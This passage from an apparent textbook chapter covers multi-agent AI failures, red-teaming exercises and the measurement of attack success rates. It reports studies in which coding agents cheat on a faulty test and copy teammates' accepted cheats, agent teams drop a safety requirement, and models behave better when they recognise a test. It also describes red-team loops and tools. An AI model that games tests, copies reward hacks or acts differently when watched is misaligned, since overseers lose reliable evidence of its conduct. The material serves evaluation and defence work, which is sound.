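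| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
| Checking the task (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

An agent working alone can also fail in many of these ways. Repeating steps and acting against one's own reasoning make up 29% of the total, while failing to ask, ignoring input and withholding information make up less than 10%. The shares therefore don't show that teamwork caused most of the failures. They do suggest that a developer should write into the contract when each agent must stop, which is easy to forget.

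*AgentAsk* (2025) examined 824 logs message by message and concluded that a single error in a message can spread along a chain of agents until the whole system fails. Kim and colleagues found that a central coordinator catches some of these errors.

The MAST list is also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) studied problems that developers reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found that 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. That figure depends on how the types are matched. When the researchers inspected 50 of the problems individually, they judged that MAST could not express 78% of them, compared with 66% when they matched the same 50 by type. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists several other failures that arise only when agents work for different people and keep private information. It also notes that some MAST failures, such as losing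 a shared conversation history, cannot occur in such teams.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole

A requirement that applies to the whole system can go unmet because every agent leaves it to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000.

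Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. No program could treat every patient with sepsis and stay within budget, so the experiment measured which goal the agents favoured. In some runs one agent wrote the whole program. In others a project manager divided it into eight modules and gave each to a different coding agent, all using the same model.

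Teams based on Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent using the same model. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about 5 or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. The same model made a different choice about patients' lives when it worked in a team, though this was not simply disobedience, because a team that kept closer to the budget was following one of its instructions.

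Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because the experiment did not assign the behaviours at random and relied on a language model to judge which had occurred.

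Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Reviews by other agents failed to close the gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The best remedy had two parts:

- The project manager wrote a safety document for the whole system before dividing up the work, which raised the share of cases caught by 15 points when used alone.
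- One coding agent became the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any module, which raised the share by 26 points when used alone.

Together they raised it by 32 points, enough to match or exceed the single agent. The document did not lead agents to test the program more often, so it probably worked by making each agent more cautious.

The same remedy helped when agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, though teams of Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below a single agent. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, at 3 points. A model's behaviour in one team therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour in another. All the models were Anthropic's, and nobody has repeated the test with other companies' models.

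In the drug review, a lead agent could be responsible for ensuring that the final report does not overstate the drug's benefit. It would need access to every module's output and permission to send work back. An agent that saw only the final text could do little more than ask for softer wording.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents that share their work can also copy each other's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass it, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and only 7% of those agents cheated when working alone.

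Teams had a shared record of the code each agent had submitted. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In one experiment, 33% of agents cheated while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted.

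Catching a cheat was not enough to stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. They could still read the code and see how to pass the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning, 82% of agents copied a cheat that the record had marked as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

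Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. When these networks moved on to a new problem, none of the agents cheated. But in a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. Fresh agents that took over with only the earlier agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

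Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task.

These results give information hiding a new use, because agents that know only each other's interfaces cannot copy each other's cheats. A developer can keep rejected work out of the shared record, start each task in a fresh context, and give agents a way to report a faulty test without being penalised for failing it.

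### A compiler built by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini in February 2026, describes a large example of agents joining their work. Sixteen agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates source code in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build the Linux operating system for three families of processor.

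The agents had no coordinator. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and chose its own task, usually the most obvious problem left. It claimed the task by saving a small text file in a shared folder, and the version control system stopped two agents from claiming the same task. When it finished, the agent merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and released the claim. Some agents had special roles, such as removing duplicate code or improving the documentation.

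The division of work depended as much on the tests as on the agents. Early on, hundreds of separate tests were failing, so each agent could pick a different one. Later, each agent took a different small program that the compiler could not yet build. This stopped working when the agents reached the kernel, the core of Linux, because building it is one enormous task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it in their own way and overwrote each other's changes.

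Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that already built the kernel correctly:

1. A program picks a random set of the kernel's files for the new compiler and has GCC compile the rest.
2. If the kernel works, the fault is not in the chosen files.
3. If the kernel fails, the program gives some of the chosen files back to GCC and tries again, until it has narrowed down the fault.

Each agent could now work on a different bug in a different file, but some pairs of files worked separately and failed together. Such pairs are much harder to find by chance. If the new compiler compiles a random 10% of the files in each build, it will compile a particular file in one build in ten, but a particular pair in only about one in a hundred. Carlini found the pairs by delta debugging, which repeatedly shrinks a failing set to the smallest set that still fails.

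The method requires a trusted version of every part, which most projects lack. A smaller form of the method would work in the drug review. If the pooled result looks wrong, the team can replace half of the outcome module's records with ones a person has extracted and see whether the problem disappears.

The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of most standard test suites, and Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed. It also had several defects:

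- It could not produce the compact code that Linux needs at the start of booting on some processors. Its version took up more than 60 kilobytes, and the limit was 32, so it called GCC for that step.
- Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn compiled code into a finished program, were still unreliable.
- Its output ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

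Carlini tried hard to fix several of these, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. Stricter automatic testing of every change had earlier reduced this problem but not eliminated it.

### Larger teams

The software company Cursor had already used a much larger team of agents to build a web browser. In January 2026, its chief executive said that the agents had worked for a week without human help and produced a browser that "kind of works" (Fortune, 2026). The code ran to about 1.6 million lines. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a programmer who responded by directing a single agent for three days and got a working browser in 20,000 lines. The two browsers may not have had the same features, and a person guided the single agent, but the comparison suggests that much of the larger team's code was unnecessary.

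Cursor then changed how its agents coordinated. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compares the old and new swarms on rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation alone. In both swarms, planning agents divided the work. In one of the old failures, which Lin calls split-brain design, two planners who did not know about each other built the same thing in different ways. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a summary of Lin's results, gives these figures for the same model and task:

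| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 68,000 | 1,000 |
| Conflicts between changes | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Lines of code in the finished engine | 64,305 | 9,908 |

One remedy was to have planners write their decisions where the others could see them. Adding an agent to resolve conflicts had not worked in the browser project because, according to The Decoder, it created more bottlenecks than it removed. Preventing two agents from making the same decision was more effective than reconciling their work afterwards, as Parnas would have expected. With the model Grok 4.5, the new swarm passed 80% of a hidden test suite in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old one less than two hours in.

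Teams have since grown much larger. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, about 88 hours after the first agents started. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison, they sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on that problem, more than 900 times the output of the compiler project. Formalising the proof in the language Lean took another 17 hours. A proof checker verifies how the parts fit together as well as each part, so an error in a message could waste time but could not remain in the final proof. Compilers and drug reviews have no equivalent check, so their developers have to rely on several imperfect ones.

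### Checks that miss the same faults

Suppose a system has three checks and each misses 10% of faults. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same fault once in 1,000 faults on average (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that half of each check's misses have a shared cause. In the drug review, a program and two judge models might all compare the records with the same scanned text, from which the scanning software has dropped some minus signs. All three checks miss the same 5% of faults because of the shared cause. Each check independently misses another 5% of faults, or 5.3% of the remaining 95%. All three miss the same fault this way for only 0.95 × 0.053³ = 0.014% of all faults. In total, about 5% of faults get past all three checks, 50 times as many as if all misses were independent.

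Adding checks of the same kind hardly helps. The third check reduces the share of missed faults from 5.3% to 5.0%, and a fourth would leave it at 5.0%. One person comparing the records with the original printed reports would help much more, because the scanning error would not affect that person. If the person also missed 10% of faults, independently of the other checks, about 0.5% would get past all four.

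A developer can measure the overlap by planting faults and counting how many get past every check. If the checks were independent, fewer than one of 200 planted faults would get past all of them on average, but in this example about ten would. The planted faults have to include the kinds that a shared cause might hide. If the team plants them by editing records after the scan, every check will compare the edited records with text that is otherwise correct, so the test will not reveal the missing minus signs.

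## Adversarial testing: what can be specified and what cannot

Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, is a search for inputs or situations that make a system behave badly. It is harder to divide into modules than the drug review because a red team is partly looking for failures that nobody has thought of, whereas the drug-review team knew what it wanted from each report.

One entry in the task collection from Ought's 2022 prize proposed an assistant for red teams. The entry clearly specifies what the assistant may receive: the parameters of the model under test, a description of how the developers trained it, or samples of its behaviour. The output is a prompt that makes the model produce something "bad", but the entry explains "bad" only with examples such as inaccurate, discriminatory or violent text.

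In two of the entry's three instances, the model's training defines what counts as bad. One model was trained to write fiction in which nobody gets hurt, and another to avoid suggesting anything illegal. The third model gives career advice, and the assistant has to make it give "bad advice". The sample answer is a message from a worried person with military training, but whether the advice is bad depends on the model's reply, which the entry doesn't include. The entry also doesn't specify who checks that a prompt works, how many tries the assistant gets, or what a real attacker could do.

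Two years later, red teams at large companies had not settled these matters either. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed recent exercises and the research literature, and found significant questions about what "red teaming" meant. They thought it was valuable but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They also wrote a bank of questions for people planning an exercise.

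### The steps of an exercise

An exercise can be divided into seven steps. The example in the table comes from *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested an office assistant that takes part in group chats. An administrator has told the assistant in a private conversation about a client's contract, and the attacker is an ordinary member of the group.

| Step | Receives | Returns | In the group-chat test |
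|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What the system does, who uses it and what it can reach | Who might attack, with what access, and what counts as a failure | Group members must not learn what the administrator said in private |
| Scenario | The threat model | A starting state, an objective and limits on the attacker | The assistant knows the contract details, and the attacker can only write to the group |
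| Attempt | The scenario and the results of earlier attempts | One message or a series of messages | The attacker's side of a conversation |
| Execution | The attempt and a system in its starting state | A record of messages, actions and changes, or an error | Everything the assistant wrote and did |
| Judgement | The record and the definition of failure | Success, no success or too little evidence | Whether contract details appeared in the group |
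| Aggregation | All the verdicts | A rate, with the rule for calculating it | The share of attempts that led to a leak |
| Report | Rates, records and conditions | Findings that someone else can reproduce and act on | An account for the assistant's developers |

Zhou and colleagues fix everything in a scenario except the attack. The security policy specifies what the assistant must protect, and each testing tool generates its own attacks within the limits. Several tools can therefore work on the same scenario. A separate program, not the tool, determines whether an attack succeeded. It checks the group's messages because the assistant might claim to have shared the details without doing so, or share them without mentioning it in its final reply.

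The judgement step needs a third verdict, besides success and no success, for attempts where the message never reached the assistant or the run timed out, because the assistant did not resist anything in those cases. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts succeed and 40 never arrive. The success rate is 10% of all attempts but 17% of the 60 that arrived, so counting failed deliveries as resistance would make the assistant look safer than it is.

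These steps follow the order of the work, which Parnas warned against, and one decision can affect several of them. If the company decides that a client's name, as well as the price, is confidential, then the scenario, the judgement and the report all change. As in the drug review, the remedy is to put the definition of failure in one module and have the others get it from there.

### Tools made of interchangeable parts

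PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for red teaming AI systems, reached version 1.1 in September 2026, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*. Microsoft divides it into datasets of prompts, converters that change a prompt's form, targets that receive the prompt, scorers that evaluate the response, and attacks that run the other parts in order. A team can send one dataset to many targets, or skip conversion by using a converter that does nothing.

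The components share a memory, so they are not completely separate. A chat model needs the earlier messages in its conversation, and a later step may need the address of a file that an earlier one saved. Version 1.0, released in July 2026, introduced a new memory model and renamed several core concepts, so teams had to migrate their old scripts and stored results. Microsoft also admits that some scenarios don't fit the components and require a change to the architecture.

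Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests models for misbehaviour in longer conversations. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes three roles in the current version. An auditor model receives a seed, a short description of a situation to explore, then invents the details and plays the user and any tools for up to 30 turns. The target is the model under test. A judge model reads the conversation, scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as flattery, and cites the messages that support each score. Petri includes more than 170 seeds, and a full run takes a few hours. In the third version, Anthropic separated the auditor from the target so that users could change either one alone. It also handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the results would not depend on a company that sells models.

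Someone still has to write Petri's seeds. Bloom, a companion tool, starts from a description of a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had four stages: one model worked out what the behaviour involved, another invented scenarios, a third conducted the conversations and a fourth judged them. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the current version keeps the first two stages and passes their output, a set of seeds and a scoring guide, to Petri's auditor and judge.

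Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for discovering that a behaviour exists and Bloom for measuring how often it occurs. Petri's auditor can go back to an earlier point in a conversation and continue differently, which helps it explore. But one Petri conversation may contain several attempts, so the share of conversations with a high score is a poor measure of how often ordinary users would see the behaviour. For this reason, Bloom's original version ran each conversation without going back.

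Swapping a module can change the result even when the new one has the same interface. Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed some models to behave oddly, then tried four models as the module that conducts the conversations. One of the behaviours was a tone that grew steadily more peppy. With GPT-5 conducting, the altered model scored only about one point higher than the normal one on the ten-point scale, compared with about six points higher with each of the other three. All four accepted a scenario and returned a conversation, as the interface required, but GPT-5 was much worse at bringing out this behaviour.

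A contract for such a module therefore needs a measured detection rate on known faults. In a test of this kind, with Claude Opus 4.1 conducting the conversations, Bloom distinguished altered models from normal ones for nine of ten odd behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model already did about as much as the altered one. The models were altered through prompt instructions, which probably produce more obvious faults than training does, so the detection rate for real faults could be lower.

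### Separating the critic from the proposer

Automated red teaming usually runs in a loop. A program executes an attempt, and a judge decides whether it succeeded. If it failed, a critic explains why and a proposer writes the next attempt. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) tested whether the target agent should act as its own critic or proposer.

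| Critic | Proposer | Attempts succeeded on |
|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% of tasks |
| Target | Separate session | 63.2% of tasks |
| Target | Target | 46.2% of tasks |

Within each comparison, the same model filled every role, so the differences came from the context each session had. The target had everything it had seen and done, whereas an outside critic had only what the program passed to it. Removing the target's reasoning from its context lowered later success by 6 to 17 percentage points. The target was a poor proposer partly because it often refused to help attack itself. Refusals rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8% when it took over as proposer.

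In the best arrangement, only the criticism passed between the two sessions. This fits the earlier evidence on handoffs. Diagnosis needs a lot of context, so the session that already has the context should do it, and the resulting diagnosis is short enough to pass on. The experiment used simulated applications where a program could verify success by inspecting the system's final state. A loop like this has much less information to use when the judge cannot tell whether an attempt succeeded.

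### The judgement calls that remain

Modular tools carry out a red-teaming exercise, but people still decide much of what its results mean. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that red teaming involves many judgement calls, even though it looks like a well-defined job for an AI agent. These include which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment, how to interpret a record and how to present the results.

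Microsoft's experience supports them on the choice of behaviours. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew eight lessons from red teaming more than 100 of the company's AI products, and the first was to understand what the system can do and where people will use it. A wrong dose that is harmless in a story could kill someone if it came from a hospital's assistant. Microsoft describes each finding by the actor involved, the methods used, the weakness in the system and the impact. The actor may be benign, such as a customer who receives dangerous advice without trying to provoke it. A team can use this format to describe any failure it finds, but the format doesn't specify which failures to look for.

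The choice of test cases still matters when a model makes it. When Gupta and colleagues had models write political questions for a test of bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. A company might reach different conclusions about its chatbot's politics depending on which set it used. Gupta and colleagues say that checking sample scenarios needs more human attention than any other part of the process.

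The environment has to be realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, as peralice found with Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures against this, and Anthropic also gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code for building scenarios. A later addition, Dish, runs the target with the prompt and software it has in real use. But some unrealistic features are necessary to the test. To see whether a model will report fraud, a tester has to put a fraud where the model will find it, although a model would rarely come across one so easily in ordinary work.

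Zhou and colleagues had the opposite problem, since their applications were real and they had to decide which parts to fake. They replaced Gmail with an emulator and a stock-trading service with a simulation so that they could reset everything between runs. They kept the steps each application used to handle an email or an order, because those steps could determine whether an attack worked. This required someone who knew each application well enough to tell which parts could be replaced and which had to stay.

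Reading the record takes judgement unless the failure is a plain event like a leaked contract. Petri's documentation briefly describes its "concerning" dimension as one where the target "does something concretely concerning or dangerous", which is not much more precise than Ought's "bad". A vague dimension is useful in exploration because it lets the judge flag something that fits none of the other 37, but a person then has to read the conversation and decide whether it matters.

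### When to stop

A red team can always make another attempt, but the calculation used for a module's success rate still applies. If 300 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attempts produced in the same way would succeed. This bound doesn't cover the different attempts that an attacker with a better idea will make.

A clean result may also mean that the testing tool was weak. Zhou and colleagues tried four tools, including PyRIT, on 46 scenarios in ten applications. Each tool's verified success rate was between 21.0% and 25.4%, and together the four succeeded in 18 scenarios. In the other 28, it is unknown whether the application had a weakness that all four tools missed. A team using only one of the tools would have left more scenarios unresolved.

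Comparing the faults found by two teams gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so if the teams worked independently, it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, leaving about four. This estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the easier faults. Two teams with the same tools may find almost the same faults and still miss most of them.

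The budget often determines when testing stops. It is better to set the budget, the time and the number of attempts in advance, because a team that stops as soon as it finds a failure, or as soon as it stops finding them, misrepresents how common failures are.

### Why parts of the work resist specification

An ordinary test checks for a failure that its author described in advance. If the office assistant's developers could list every way it might leak a contract, they could write a test for each one and would not need a red team. The statement specification of a red-team exercise ("find out how this assistant can go wrong") may be clear enough, but part of its solution specification cannot be written until the red team has found a failure.

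Once a red team has found a problem, testing for it again is easier. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a tool that lets engineers turn a red team's finding into an automatic test and run it whenever they change the agent. The test checks what the agent did, such as which tools it called and what side effects followed. Engineers can require a safe result in a certain share of runs, and Microsoft gives 80% as an example.

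If engineers run a test ten times and require eight safe results, an agent that is safe in only 70% of runs will still pass 38% of the time. An agent that is safe in 80% of runs will act unsafely at least once in ten runs 89% of the time, so the threshold is far too low for a harmful action that an attacker can attempt repeatedly. Rubinlake advises against letting PyRIT's results block a release, because PyRIT's scorers are often models that vary from run to run and raise false alarms. This objection is weaker for a test that checks for a particular tool call, which ordinary code can detect.

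Contracts are also little help against someone who breaks them on purpose. Under Meyer's rule, a module doesn't have to satisfy its postconditions when its caller violates a precondition. Attackers look for such calls. If a bank's assistant pays out a customer's savings in response to one, the bank can't use the improper request as an excuse. For security, the developer has to specify what a module must never do, whatever input it receives.

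An attack can also succeed without violating any module's contract. In the drug review, someone who wanted the drug to look effective could forge a trial report. The outcome module would extract the forged figures and the pooling module would combine them, both correctly. Only a test of the whole system, including where its reports come from, would reveal the problem. Similarly, Microsoft says the most expensive safety failures it sees usually go back to an early design decision that nobody questioned, such as giving an agent access to a tool. Microsoft's second tool, Clarity, uses several AI reviewers to look for possible failures from different angles, including security and human error, before the team writes any code.

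Finally, a fixed test loses its value once developers train the target model on it. Suppose the model fails 20 of 100 scenarios, and after further training it fails only one. It may have become safer, or it may have learned those 100 scenarios and still fail about a fifth of other scenarios. The old test can't distinguish these cases, but 100 new scenarios can, because the model would fail about one of them in the first case and about 20 in the second.

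Bloom addresses this by generating new scenarios from the same description each time. This means two runs are never quite the same test, so Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish the full configuration with every result. In their own experiments, the rates mostly varied little between runs, but individual scenarios that only sometimes brought out the behaviour gave very different scores when repeated.

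### What an attack success rate measures

The aggregation step usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that the judge counts as successful. Companies and researchers compare these rates to decide which model is safer or which defence works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many such comparisons are meaningless. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which has a definite value only after the testers specify three things:

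- The success criterion, s, determines whether a response R to a request P counts as misbehaviour.
- The distribution of goals, D, determines what attackers want and how often they want it.
- The conditions, C, cover what attackers know, what they can do and what resources they have.

Testers have no direct access to the distribution of goals or to the criterion, s. They use a finite list of requests in place of the distribution and a judge, J, in place of the criterion. The criterion is like an expert who always applies a company's policy correctly, and the judge is an imperfect imitation of that expert. Testers therefore see J's verdicts, but they want to know which verdicts would be correct under s.

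Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate measures its probability well. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition conceptual coherence and the second measurement validity. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it had.

A precise criterion can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a tester could define misbehaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Judges would agree on every verdict, but the measured rate of misbehaviour would have nothing to do with safety.

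### How many attempts?

An attack success rate is often the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeed, and a goal may count as achieved if any one of many attempts succeeds. Suppose each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Two testers could therefore report 1% and 63% for the same system if one counts attempts and the other counts goals.

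The first figure is useful when an attacker gets only one chance, perhaps because the company closes accounts after a suspicious request, and the second when the attacker can keep trying. But the calculation assumes that every goal has the same 1% chance of success on each attempt. If 1% of goals succeed on every attempt and the rest never do, the success rate after 100 attempts per goal is still 1%.

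Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a well-known study, which reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The new method produced 392 responses for each goal and used the most promising one, while the older method produced only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so the study's figures can't show which method is better.

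Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how much repetition achieves by itself. Another study had compared 17 attack methods, allowing about 50 attempts per goal, and the best had succeeded on 88% of goals against Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the same 160 requests 50 times each, with no attack method and at a setting that made its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. Most of the 17 methods had scored below 60%, though the comparison is approximate because the two experiments used different judges. A new method should be called effective only if it beats plain repetition.

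The list of requests also included some that did not break AI companies' rules, though it was meant to contain only ones that did. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten political requests, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The study counted answers to acceptable requests as successful attacks, which must account for some of the 83%.

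### Correcting for the judge

A judge's mistakes change the rate in a predictable way. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes it recognises, and its specificity is the share of unsuccessful attempts it correctly rejects. If the true success rate is α and each goal gets one attempt, then on average

observed rate = sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α).

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity reports a rate of 12%. Solving for α gives

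α = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.082,

so the true rate is about 8%. Of 1,000 attempts, about 82 really succeeded, and the judge recognised 74 of them. It also counted 46 of the 918 unsuccessful attempts as successes, which brings the total to 120. More than a third of the "successes" in the report never happened.

When successes are rare, the estimated true rate depends mostly on the judge's specificity. A specificity of 98% would imply a true rate of 11.4%, while 89% would imply only 1.3%. A team that checked the judge on 100 unsuccessful attempts and found five mistakes could not rule out either specificity. It would need to label many more responses by hand to narrow down the true rate.

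False alarms become much worse when one success in many attempts is enough. If the same judge evaluates a perfectly safe system and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it wrongly marks at least one of 100 attempts at a goal as a success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%. A person should therefore confirm the successes before anyone reports such a rate.

The judge may also make different mistakes on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, it recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks considerably less safe, although the two are equally safe. Similarly, two judges marked Claude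 2.1 as harmful more often than other models because of the way it responded safely. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's accuracy separately for every system and every attack method in a comparison.

### Eight judges and the same responses

All these corrections assume that the testers have a criterion. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined where 76 red-teaming papers got theirs. Of the 76, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, 18 left it to the model used as the judge, and 23 gave none.

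Wan and colleagues then applied eight judges from these papers to the same set of responses. They used 520 requests, two attack methods and two older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses to the first attack method by hand, following a written guideline, and counted 48 successful attacks, or 4.6%. The table compares four of the judges with those labels.

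| Judge | How it decides | Successes missed (of 48) | Other responses counted as successes (of 992) | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Looks for phrases that signal a refusal | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Asks whether the text is unsafe | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | Asks whether the response clearly does what the request asked | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Scores the response without seeing the request | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

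Of these four judges, OpenAI Moderation came closest to the human rate, but 45 of the 58 successes it reported were wrong, and it missed most of the real ones. These two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out, so a team that checked only the overall rate would have trusted this judge and given its developers a list of supposed failures that were mostly harmless.

The choice of judge also changed which model looked safer, and could have changed which one a paper recommended. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests with Llama 2 and 5.0% with Llama 3, a difference well within chance. With OpenAI Moderation as the judge, the rates were 3.5% and 7.7%, mainly because it flagged Llama 3's refusals when they mentioned bombs or other weapons. With the HarmBench classifier, they were 4.4% and 1.9%, because it missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and reviews. The HarmBench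 difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Even the choice of cutoff changes the measured success rate. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, the same rate as the human labels. Counting only scores of 5, as some of the papers did, gave 1.3%.

Some of these differences are errors, but others reflect disagreement about what counts as harm. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand their victim's underwear, two judges flagged it for violence and two treated it as a parody. The model had arguably complied, but no reader would have believed the story. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model complied from whether its output could do harm, and their guideline weighs the two differently by subject. Step-by-step instructions for weapon-making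 count even if they would not work, but fake news counts only if it could plausibly mislead someone.

All eight judges rated the second attack method more effective than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A developer can therefore trust a very large gap between two methods more than a gap of a few points between two models. One person supplied all the labels in the study and could not check every claim, such as those about the history of an unfamiliar country, and the models are several years old. Newer judges may agree more often, but somebody will still have to decide whether a parody counts.

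### A contract for a red-team exercise

The company with the office assistant could write most of its exercise down before it starts:

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | A price, date or name from the private conversation appears in the group. A promise to share it does not count. |
| Goals | 40 confidential details, which the contracts department chooses before testing begins. |
| Conditions | The attacker is an ordinary member who can only write to the group and knows that a contract exists. Each goal gets ten attempts, and the assistant returns to its starting state after each one. |
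| Judge | A program searches the group's messages for the details. A person reads every record it flags and 100 others chosen at random. |
| No verdict | Attempts that never reached the assistant or ended in an error go into a separate count. |
| Aggregation | The share of all attempts that succeeded, and the share of goals with at least one success in ten attempts. |
| Retesting | Every confirmed leak becomes an automatic test. New scenarios replace the old ones before the next exercise. |
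| Open search | Two people who did not write the other clauses spend three days looking for any behaviour the company would regret. They return records and explanations but no rate. |

The program in the judge clause will miss a paraphrased leak, such as "a little under two million" for a price of £1.95 million. The person reading 100 random records may find such leaks if they are common, but would probably miss them if they occur in only a few of the 400 attempts. A judge model could check all 400 for paraphrases, but the person would then have more false alarms to read.

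The open search has no success rate because its results depend on the two testers as much as on the assistant. The testers might discover that the assistant never reveals the contract but tells the group which members the administrator has complained about. No other clause covers this disclosure. The company would then have to decide whether it counts as a failure and, if so, add it to the criterion and choose new goals to measure how often it happens.

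## Research and other work without agreed criteria

Research is hard to divide into modules when experts disagree about which results are good. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, this could lead a company to release a dangerous AI system while believing it safe. A leading proposal in the field is to hand more and more of the research to AI agents. Other researchers have shown that agents can already do some of this work well if someone specifies how to score the results.

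### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

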